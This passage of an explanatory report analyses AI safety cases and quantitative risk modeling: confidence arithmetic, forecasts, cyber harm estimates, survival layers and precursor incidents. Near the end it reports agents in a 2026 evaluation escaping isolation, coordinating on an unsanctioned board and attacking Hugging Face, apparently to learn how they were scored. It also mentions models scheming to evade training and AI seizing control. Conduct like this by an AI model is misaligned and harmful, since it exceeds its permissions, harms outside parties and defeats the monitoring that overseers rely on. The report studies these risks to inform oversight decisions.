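The template treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work could assign each claim a probability and use these to calculate the probability of the conclusion. Until then, the safety case can only be accepted or rejected. An executive who reads that the risk is not unacceptable cannot tell whether the developer is 80% or 99.9% sure.

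The test scores lose information in the same way. Suppose the limit is an apprentice's score on the exercises, 40 out of 100. Scores of 39 and 5 would support the same claim about a system, although a slightly better prompt might lift the 39 above the limit. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, for example by testing the system on easier versions of a task to find out how far it is from being able to do the dangerous one.

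Goemans and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" with a number because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably. Two readers can therefore accept the same case while one has in mind a 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack and the other a 0.01% chance. An inability argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) has the same yes-or-no form and lists capability limits that the system must not cross. The paper offers it only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

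### How sure each of seven parts must be

Barrett and colleagues tried to restore the missing confidence using Assurance 2.0, safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for assessing safety cases. Developers first build a logically valid argument, then search for defeaters (reasons to doubt it) and try to resolve them. Finally, they judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

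Assurance 2.0 has its own test for accepting or rejecting a claim. Evidence rarely makes a claim certain, so assessors reason as if the claim were true once the evidence is weighty enough. They also look at how much the evidence changed their belief. If they were 90% sure before an evaluation and 92% sure after, the evaluation contributed little. Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how weighty the evidence must be, so whoever sets that level makes the kind of value judgement that Rudner described.

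The method assigns probabilities only after this step. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a fragment of the cyber case, the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to update the safety case within the next five, and the company has to shut the system down within one more. The figures are hypothetical.

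| Part of the argument | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that monitoring takes at most one day | 60% | 40% |
| Assumption linking that evidence to the claim | 80% | 20% |
| Evidence that the update takes at most five days | 90% | 10% |
| Assumption linking that evidence to the claim | 90% | 10% |
| Evidence that the shutdown takes at most one day | 80% | 20% |
| Assumption that the shutdown test was realistic | 70% | 30% |
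| Assumption that there are no delays between the steps | 80% | 20% |
| **All seven** | **17% (multiplied)** | **150% (added)** |

If the seven parts are independent, multiplying the confidences gives the probability that all of them hold. Adding the doubts gives a more cautious answer. The chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure, so the overall confidence is at least 100% minus that sum. Here the sum is above 100%, so the method gives no useful lower bound. Barrett and colleagues write that this method also assumes independence, but the bound is valid however the parts depend on one another. It is exact when no two parts can fail together.

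Now suppose an executive wants to be 95% sure of the fragment, with equal confidence in each part:

- **Adding the doubts:** seven equal doubts may total at most 5%, so each may be at most 0.05/7, or 0.71%. Each part needs a confidence of 99.29%.
- **Multiplying the confidences:** if each part has confidence p, then p⁷ must equal 0.95. The seventh root of 0.95 is 99.27%.

The answers are close because two parts rarely fail at once when the doubts are small. A complete safety case has many more parts, which makes the requirement stricter.

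| Number of independent parts | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each part is at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 36% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 8% |

Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% confidence in any claim in the fragment. The shutdown claim, for instance, requires forecasting whether executives would switch off a product that earns money.

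The 17% is the probability that every part of the argument holds. The conclusion can be true even if a part fails, so a low product does not mean that the conclusion is probably false. For example, if monitoring takes two days and the update takes three, one part has failed, but the company can still meet the seven-day limit. If the conclusion is 50% likely to be true whenever some part fails, its overall probability is 17% plus half of the remaining 83%, or about 59%.

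### Shared errors and separate arguments

Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely. As with correlated causal links, this overlap raises the probability that every part holds. In the fragment, that probability rises from 17% to at most 60%, which is the confidence in the weakest part.

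Overlap has the opposite effect on separate arguments for the same claim. Suppose a developer has two arguments that a system cannot do serious damage, and each is 80% likely to be sound. If they are independent, both fail only 4% of the time, so the developer can be 96% sure that at least one is sound. Two independent arguments at about 91.5% each give the same confidence as a single argument at 99.3%.

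Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would ruin both arguments, such as a hidden ability that neither kind of test could bring out. If each argument is still 80% likely to be sound overall, the chance that both fail rises from 4% to about 7.4%. Adding more arguments with the same weakness can never bring the chance that they all fail below 5%.

Additional evidence is most valuable when it could have exposed a mistake in the earlier evidence. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability and runs another test, which a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. If the test has the same blind spots as the earlier ones, a model with the ability might also fail it 70% of the time, so a failure would raise the developer's confidence only to 84%. If the test were designed differently, and a model with the ability would fail it only 40% of the time,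 a failure would raise the developer's confidence to 90%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety case can contain a very low estimate of risk and still leave a high risk, because the estimate applies only if the argument is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Let c be the probability that the argument is sound, r the risk if it is, and s the risk if it is not. Then:

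**total risk = c·r + (1 − c)·s**

Suppose a developer estimates in a safety case that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million. Suppose also that the case is 95% likely to be sound, and that the risk is one in a hundred if it is not. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0005, roughly 500 times the claimed figure. This is the same calculation as for the unreliable risk model earlier, but here almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the case is unsound.

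| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| The claimed risk falls to one in a billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| The case is 99% likely to be sound | 1 in 10,000 |
| The risk if the case is wrong falls to one in 10,000 | 1 in 168,000 |

Calculating the claimed risk more precisely would therefore be almost useless. The developer should pay outsiders to look for errors, or add a safeguard that still works if the argument is wrong. Without such a safeguard, the case would have to be about 99.99% likely to be sound to bring the total risk down to two in a million. If the case had only seven equally uncertain parts, each would have to be about 99.9986% likely to be sound.

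s cannot be estimated from the safety case, because it is the risk if the case is wrong. A reasonable starting point is the risk experts would have estimated without the case. This may be low enough for a weak model that resembles many harmless ones that a flawed argument makes little difference, but it may be much higher than one in a hundred if the model's abilities have already alarmed its testers.

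### Are numbers for confidence worth having?

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods for measuring confidence in a safety case and one had a positive view. They also cite a 2017 review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that supporters of these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on historical cases. Some of the methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is ready for use.

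Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape this criticism because it uses cautious formulas and attaches numbers only to arguments that have already passed a logic check. But a cautious formula still gives an overconfident result if the people who supply the inputs are overconfident. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values have little significance, and they recommend the numbers mainly for comparisons and for less critical systems.

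Comparisons can be useful even if the absolute values are wrong. The seven-part fragment has two defeaters: some past attacks stayed undetected for weeks, and executives might ignore the shutdown plan under pressure. Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence in the monitoring evidence from 60% to 85%, which would raise the overall confidence from 17% to 25%. They assume that refuting the doubt about executives would raise confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80% to 90%, which would raise the overall confidence only to 20%. When the confidences are multiplied, this ranking stays the same whatever the confidence in the other five parts.

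Guesses can also look more precise than they are. To estimate how likely the template's defeaters are to hold, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play experts from different fields and revise their answers over up to five rounds. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth, that a model would scheme to evade the extra training, was 19%. If the defeaters are independent, the chance that none of them holds is about 0.03%, although Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve most of them with further work.

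Ten repetitions of the procedure gave nearly the same estimates, so it is reproducible. But 50 copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel had also been better calibrated than the human forecasts on 100 public forecasting questions, but those questions had clear answers within months, unlike a question about secret methods of attack.

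Multiplying probabilities also seems to penalize thorough work. If a developer replaces one claim at 90% with three narrower claims at 95% each, the combined figure falls to about 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result manually to account for better reasoning. Sometimes, though, the lower figure is more accurate, because the original claim depended on all three assumptions and nobody had counted them.

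Defeaters that nobody has thought of are harder to handle. In the cyber case, the developer relies on monitoring to detect new kinds of attack, but cannot be sure that it would detect one unlike any seen before. Assurance 2.0 then requires the developer to assess the remaining risk, which is difficult when nobody can describe the attack.

Reviewers can estimate how many serious defeaters they have missed. Suppose two teams search independently. The first finds ten, the second finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team therefore found 40% of the first team's defeaters. If it also found 40% of all the serious defeaters that exist, there are 20 in total, and six are still unknown. The real total is probably higher, because a defeater that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

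### Three ways to avoid false precision

To calculate a conservative Bayesian bound, an assessor uses only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the risk is at most one in a million and has no evidence about the other 5%. In the worst case, catastrophe is certain in that 5%, so the total risk could be just over 5%. If the developer can prove that the risk would be at most one in a hundred even if the safety argument failed, the bound falls to about 0.05%. This method avoids guesswork, but it would block almost every release unless the developer has independent evidence that the risk is limited even if the safety argument is wrong.

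The developer can also put a probability inside the main claim, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer when the aim is a strong argument about the level of risk. Barrett and colleagues give the example of claiming that the probability of cyber harm above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. A modest claim can support a lower estimate of total risk than an ambitious one. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that a system poses no risk at all, but 95% sure that the risk is at most 1%, and the risk is 10% if the claim it relies on is wrong. The total risk is then 4% with the ambitious claim and at most about 1.5% with the modest one. In making the modest claim, the developer also states what level of risk it considers acceptable.

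Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives a chart that puts the numerical confidence next to the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement. This is a good way to warn readers when a precise figure has weak support. Words alone are not enough, because "high confidence" may mean 90% to one reader and 99.9% to another, and the risk from a faulty argument is a hundred times as large at 90%.

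### Opponents, engineers and executives

A company that writes its own safety case has a motive to overlook defeaters. Clymer and colleagues therefore proposed that regulators review a "risk case" from independent experts alongside the developer's safety case, as if the AI system were on trial. They took the term "risk case" from Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. They also want regulators to fund these experts, so that at least as much effort goes into finding dangers as into denying them.

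Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This is a fair correction of the history, but it does not show that organised opposition is useless. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident. They hope that the two sides' biases will largely cancel out, as they are supposed to in court, but this is unlikely if the developer controls access to the model and has a hundred times the other side's budget.

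Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety cases for beginning too late. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because they do not crash in tests. In established industries a safety case therefore starts with development and continues until the system goes out of use. AI developers have mostly tried to show, just before release, that they cannot find a problem. Feakins and colleagues also complain that the cyber template supports its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument. The seven-part fragment belongs to that claim, and its low confidence suggests how much the missing argument matters.

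OpenAI has since moved part of this work to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

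The Indian Express reported that the September guidelines recommend attacking the company's own test environments to find gaps, keeping records that nobody can alter, and monitoring training so closely that few dangerous actions go unnoticed. An alert could pause a training run automatically. Such a monitor will raise many false alarms, which is reasonable when a short pause does far less harm than an escape. But the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, so they are not the continuous safety case that Feakins and colleagues want.

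A good safety case is of little use to an executive who does not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that companies now decide under time pressure and that AI can write coherent documents that no human has properly understood. They want decision-makers to show that they understand the decision, their reasons for framing it as they did, the system in its setting, and the argument for its safety. For each, decision-makers should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. A tester might ask what would happen to the safety case if monitoring took three days instead of one. Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

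Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked through two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its software. They devised tests of understanding but have not yet tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows whether the tests improve decisions. The most likely benefit of their method is that an executive who has to explain the weakest part of an argument will find it harder to treat a "yes" as certainty.

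### When a yes-or-no case is enough

A bare "yes" from a reviewer is enough if any case that passes a competent review is sure to be strong enough for the decision. How strong it must be depends on the stakes. Suppose safeguards cost $2 billion and remove 80% of the risk, and the risk is negligible unless the main claim is false, in which case there is a 1% chance of a disaster. The threshold formula from the discussion of expected loss then gives how confident a developer must be in the claim to leave the safeguards out.

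| Loss from the disaster | Confidence needed to release without safeguards |
|---|---|
| $300 billion | 17% |
| $1,000 billion | 75% |
| $10,000 billion | 97.5% |
| $100,000 billion | 99.75% |

In the $300 billion example, a yes-or-no case is good enough, because no competent reviewer would approve a claim that is only 17% likely to be true. At $1,000 billion, the developer needs to know whether its confidence is above or below 75%, which it can't learn from a "yes". A rough range, such as 80% to 95%, would be enough.

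At $100 trillion, even an argument with seven equally uncertain parts would need about 99.96% confidence in each part. Nobody has shown that an AI safety case can reach that level. The developer should add the safeguards even if every reviewer accepts the case.

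## Forecasts, risk models and incidents

The 1% chance of a disaster and the losses in the previous table were assumptions. A real developer would have to estimate both, and they depend on the last links in the chain: how many people attempt an attack, how many attempts succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does.

No experiment can test these links directly. To measure attempts, researchers would have to find people who want to commit mass murder and give half of them a model. To measure success or scale, they would have to let an attack go ahead. A public release also reaches every country at once, so no society is left without the model for comparison. Testing the model more thoroughly does not solve this problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that laboratory observations are unlikely to give certainty about how a system will behave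 elsewhere, or how it will interact with users and other systems. Developers and regulators therefore use forecasts, risk models and records of incidents instead.

### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of novices in Hong and colleagues' trial would complete all three core tasks. The respondents did not yet know the results. Some were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

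| Group | People asked | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | between the other groups | between the other groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Most people overestimated both how often the novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. The superforecasters' predicted success rates were the closest, but they implied that AI would double the rate. The virologists' predictions were much too high, but they implied an increase of only a third, which is nearer to the actual result: the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The groups were small, so these differences are noisy.

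Survey respondents also estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, similar to everyone else's.

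Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of forecasts became much narrower. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of them may just have moved towards the group. This matters to a regulator who decides by the worst case in the range, because a fall in the highest forecasts is a reason to relax a little only if the evidence caused it.

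### Does a conditional forecast show a causal link?

The respondents also estimated the risk of an outbreak given different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. In the 25% case, the success rate without AI was still 5%, so the respondents associated a fivefold uplift with roughly a doubling of the risk.

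These three answers lie almost on a straight line, with a risk of about 0.2% that is independent of novices' success, plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success. On this reading, most of the current risk comes from other sources, perhaps laboratory accidents or experts, which would explain why the risk rises so much less than the uplift.

But the forecasts do not show that the uplift would cause the extra risk. A trial that found a fivefold uplift would also be a sign that AI had improved in other ways. Suppose a forecaster attributes 0.3 of the extra 0.4 percentage points to the help such models would give experts. Safeguards that only stop novices would then lower the risk from 0.7% to 0.6%, not to 0.3%. If an outbreak costs $1,000 billion, the safeguards are worth $1 billion a year instead of $4 billion. Which figure is right therefore determines whether a developer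 should pay $2 billion a year for them.

A better survey would ask forecasters for the risk with and without a particular safeguard, given the same trial result. But they may reason that a regulator would require the safeguard only if the model had turned out to be dangerous, and so give a higher risk with the safeguard than without it. The survey could avoid this by asking them to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the safeguard is used.

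If 2028 passed without a serious AI incident, that would be little evidence of whose forecast was best, because measuring skill at forecasting rare events takes many questions. The forecasts are still useful because they cover the whole causal chain, including links that no trial can test. A regulator should treat them as informed opinion about those links, not as measurements.

### Expected harm with and without AI

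A risk model makes each step of its reasoning visible, whereas forecasters can keep theirs private. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined those probabilities. The method works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for an AI system that people use for a very wide range of tasks.

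*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts quantitative risk modeling to AI. The analyst first chooses scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method, and estimates the harm without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI model with given test scores would change each factor in that estimate. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, so it leaves out most accumulative pathways.

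The harm that AI adds in one scenario is:

**N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀**

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The first product describes the world with AI, and the second describes the world without it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this equation to cybercrime. It starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides the total among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes a baseline of 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. It then assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, 60% of which succeed. The added attacks would cost 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

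The $12 billion figure leaves out criminals who would have attacked anyway and now use AI too. If their success rate also rose to 60%, the total of 55,000 attempts would cause $132 billion in harm, $32 billion of it added by AI. The 60% is also doubtful. It comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. Multiplying the estimated success rates for the separate stages of an attack gives only 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports this sevenfold disagreement but does not resolve it.

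Over all ten kinds of attack, the estimated added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online. With the low and high baselines it is $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion, both far above the $1 billion benchmark. For a model that never completed the simulated attack, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion. Almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion therefore comes from the assumption that AI increases phishing, fraud and other common attacks by 10% to 20%, rather than from the test results.

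The total is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because it consists mostly of many small crimes, while the statute behind the $1 billion benchmark concerns a single incident. Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations contribute only about $0.01 billion, because the calculation assumes that AI hardly helps attackers carry them out. The calculation also leaves out any harm that AI prevents by improving defences. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

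### How ranges multiply

The two totals for the low and high baselines reflect uncertainty about only one factor. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for every factor. A computer then draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible harms instead of a single figure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves this step for later work.

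Suppose an estimate is the product of three factors, and the top of each factor's 90% range is ten times the bottom. Multiplying the three lowest values and then the three highest gives a range whose top is 1,000 times its bottom. If the factors are independent, this range is too wide, because all three are rarely extreme in the same direction at once. If they are also lognormally distributed, the top of the combined 90% range is 10 to the power √3, or about 54, times the bottom. If the factors are fully correlated, 1,000 is correct.

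| | Independent factors | Fully correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the 90% range divided by the bottom | 54 | 1,000 |
| Average harm if the median is $10 billion | $21 billion | $91 billion |

The average is higher than the median because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the steps of a chain are uncertain by orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not to be below 3%. This describes his beliefs well, but it is a poor basis for a decision. Suppose safeguards cost $15 billion and would remove all of the harm. They are too expensive if judged by the median harm of $10 billion, but their expected benefit is at least $21 billion. A weakness of the average is that it depends on the extreme outcomes that experts know least about.

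A regulator should therefore see the whole distribution and the assumed correlations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", since one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says that current assessments often analyse pathways one at a time. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. These networks represent correlated links properly but need many more estimates, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones. Experts are also scarce, and the panel of nine cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covered only one scenario.

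### Why biology has no number yet

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same equation to biological attacks but gives no figure. Analysts can check estimates of cybercrime against breach reports and victim surveys, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm are all guesses. No single existing test covers the whole chain, leaves room for higher scores and has been independently validated.

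As in the trials with novices, AI seems to help more with the early stages, which depend on information, than with the later, practical ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that the early gains may not matter much while the later stages are so difficult. This is only partly reassuring, because early gains still raise the overall chance of success unless the early stages are already close to certain to succeed. Suppose the early stages succeed 30% of the time and the later ones 1% of the time, for an overall rate of 0.3%. If AI raises the first figure to 90%, the overall rate triples to 0.9%, which is still low, but each success could do enormous harm.

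Some stages also have more than one route. An analyst who considers only one route underestimates the risk, as does an analyst who considers only one of several pathways to harm.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a rule instead of giving a number. Regulators could use the rule once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, with ranges, and a simulation would combine the estimates. Safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeded a limit, such as a doubling, and the uplift came from the difficult later stages. The first condition amounts to acting on a 10% probability that AI at least doubles the chance of success. The second could miss the tripling in the example above, because it came entirely from the early stages.

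### Layers of survival

For human extinction there is even less data, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such probabilities applies with full force. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, still think it helps to divide the question. In their model, humanity survives if at least one of four layers holds:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
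- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

The probability of destruction is the product of the four layers' failure probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of holding, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of holding and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. A pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of holding gets a probability of destruction between 32% and 81% (Cappelen and colleagues print 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32).

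They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to keep the risk below 5%. Optimists can use this to check that their estimates are consistent, but whether 75% is too high depends on their arguments about each layer.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but criticises such "linear" models for hiding how the layers affect one another. For example, the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the promising oversight methods depend on alignment in this way, oversight has a 25% chance of holding after alignment has failed, instead of 50%, and the overall risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%.

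The layers can also interfere with one another. Grossi imagines that an accident leads to a ban, safety research dwindles, and somebody builds a powerful system anyway. Suppose there is no technical plateau, and alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working. Without an attempted ban, the risk is 25%. Now suppose an attempted ban has a 30% chance of lasting, but if it fails, the chance that oversight works drops to 30%. The risk is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 24.5%, so the attempted ban barely reduces it.

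Grossi's last objection concerns ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown layer with a 50% chance of working halves the 6.25% probability to 3.1%, and adding four reduces it to 0.4%. Since nobody knows how many unknown layers there are, he doubts that anyone can give a number or even a range for the probability.

That conclusion is too strong for most decisions, which depend on how much a measure changes the risk. Suppose better oversight raises the chance that this layer holds from 50% to 60%, which lowers the original risk from 6.25% to 5%. An unknown layer with a 50% chance of holding would halve both risk figures, so the benefit would fall from 1.25 to about 0.6 percentage points. Either reduction in extinction risk would justify a great deal of spending. The interference between layers is the more serious objection, because it can remove the benefit altogether.

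### Pricing disasters that have not happened

An analyst can add a layer or a pathway to a model only after someone has imagined it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want institutions to imagine catastrophes systematically. They worry about the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate each scenario's probability and losses. An agency would publish the results and commission the next scenario.

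The separation is sensible because people who invent a disaster may come to find it too believable. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend scenarios in which a particular human or machine action causes the catastrophe and a different action would have prevented it. Each scenario is then a claim about causal links, and a regulator can use it to see where to intervene.

Their precedent is an American programme in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. That exercise mainly estimates how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Underwriters are good at estimating cost because they know what they have insured. To estimate likelihood, they normally rely on past claims, which do not exist for AI catastrophes. Adding up the scenarios can also give the wrong total. Suppose a scenario has a 0.1% annual probability and would cause a loss of $1,000 billion,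 so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the writers submit three versions of it and the underwriters price each version as if it covered the other two, the total is $3 billion. Scenarios that nobody has written make the total too low. The process is therefore better for finding neglected links and comparing safeguards than for estimating the total risk.

### When nothing has happened yet

Records of actual events could correct some of these guesses. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make this easier, since if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, analysts can review the model. The comparison can still be hard. In the cyber calculation, the $49.9 billion estimate for a less capable model is a tenth of the baseline, and the baseline itself is uncertain by a factor of ten. Incident databases have a different problem. *Frontier AI Safety and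 Governance 2026* (2026) cautions that growth in the number of records does not mean that incidents have grown at the same rate. Journalists and companies may be reporting more of them.

No AI catastrophe has been recorded. Suppose there have been n independent trials, each with the same probability p of a catastrophe. The probability that none of them produces one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

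A hundred harmless releases therefore rule out only probabilities above about 3% per release. The 3% is an upper limit, not a best estimate, but a 3% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $30 billion. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets a similar upper bound. That bound is weak, because the world would need about 1,000 years without an attack to rule out the forecasters' 0.3% a year.

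The bound also assumes that the probability stays the same, and AI systems change quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects the results of the simulated network attack for successive models:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
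| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The original gives Opus 4.6 a success probability below 5%, but ten failures are compatible with anything up to 26%. Pooling all 35 failures of the first three models lowers the upper limit to about 8%. Two months later, one new model succeeded in 20% of its runs and another in 60%. The earlier failures were poor evidence about these successors, although they were good evidence about the models tested.

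Partial progress gave more warning than the completion rate. The average number of completed steps rose from 11 to 16 between the two Opus models, although neither ever finished. But the average is not reliable either, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps and one finished three times as often as the other.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Analysts call a real-world event a precursor if it completes some of the steps towards a catastrophe. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) used a fault tree, a diagram of how events combine, partly to identify which precursors people should watch for. In its scenarios, AI systems improve themselves and seize control from humanity.

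In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored their work. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the breach public. The cyber safety case discussed earlier assumed that monitoring would detect a new kind of attack within one day.

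The breach settles some questions about early links by showing that AI agents can get out of a test, coordinate at scale and attack a real company without anyone telling them to. It does not show that 58% of agents (700 of 1,200) would do the same elsewhere. The agents were in contact and influenced one another, so the breach is statistically closer to one event than to 1,200 independent ones.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that it had found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the runs were independent, the rate per run is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. Runs are a better unit than actions because one such action seems to make another in the same run more likely. If the 19 actions had fallen at random across the 122 runs, they would have affected about 18 runs, not 10.

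Neither report shows how often such events would lead to a catastrophe. To cause one, the agents would also need a reason to do serious harm, the ability to do it on a large scale, and enough time before anyone stopped them. Suppose a developer raises its probability for the early links from 20% to 90% after the breach, and estimates the joint probability of the remaining links at between 0.1% and 10%.

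| | Early links | Remaining links | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | 20% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.02% to 2% |
| After the breach | 90% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.09% to 9% |

The risk is 4.5 times as high as before, whatever the true value of the remaining links, but the top of the range is still 100 times the bottom. If the developer's threshold for action is 0.05%, the breach is enough to justify acting, because the whole range is now above the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the developer is as undecided as before, and another breach of the same kind would hardly help, since the probability of the early links can rise only from 90% to 100%. The developer would learn more from evidence about the later links, such as whether agents stop when staff try to shut them down.

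## How regulators and AI developers decided before proof

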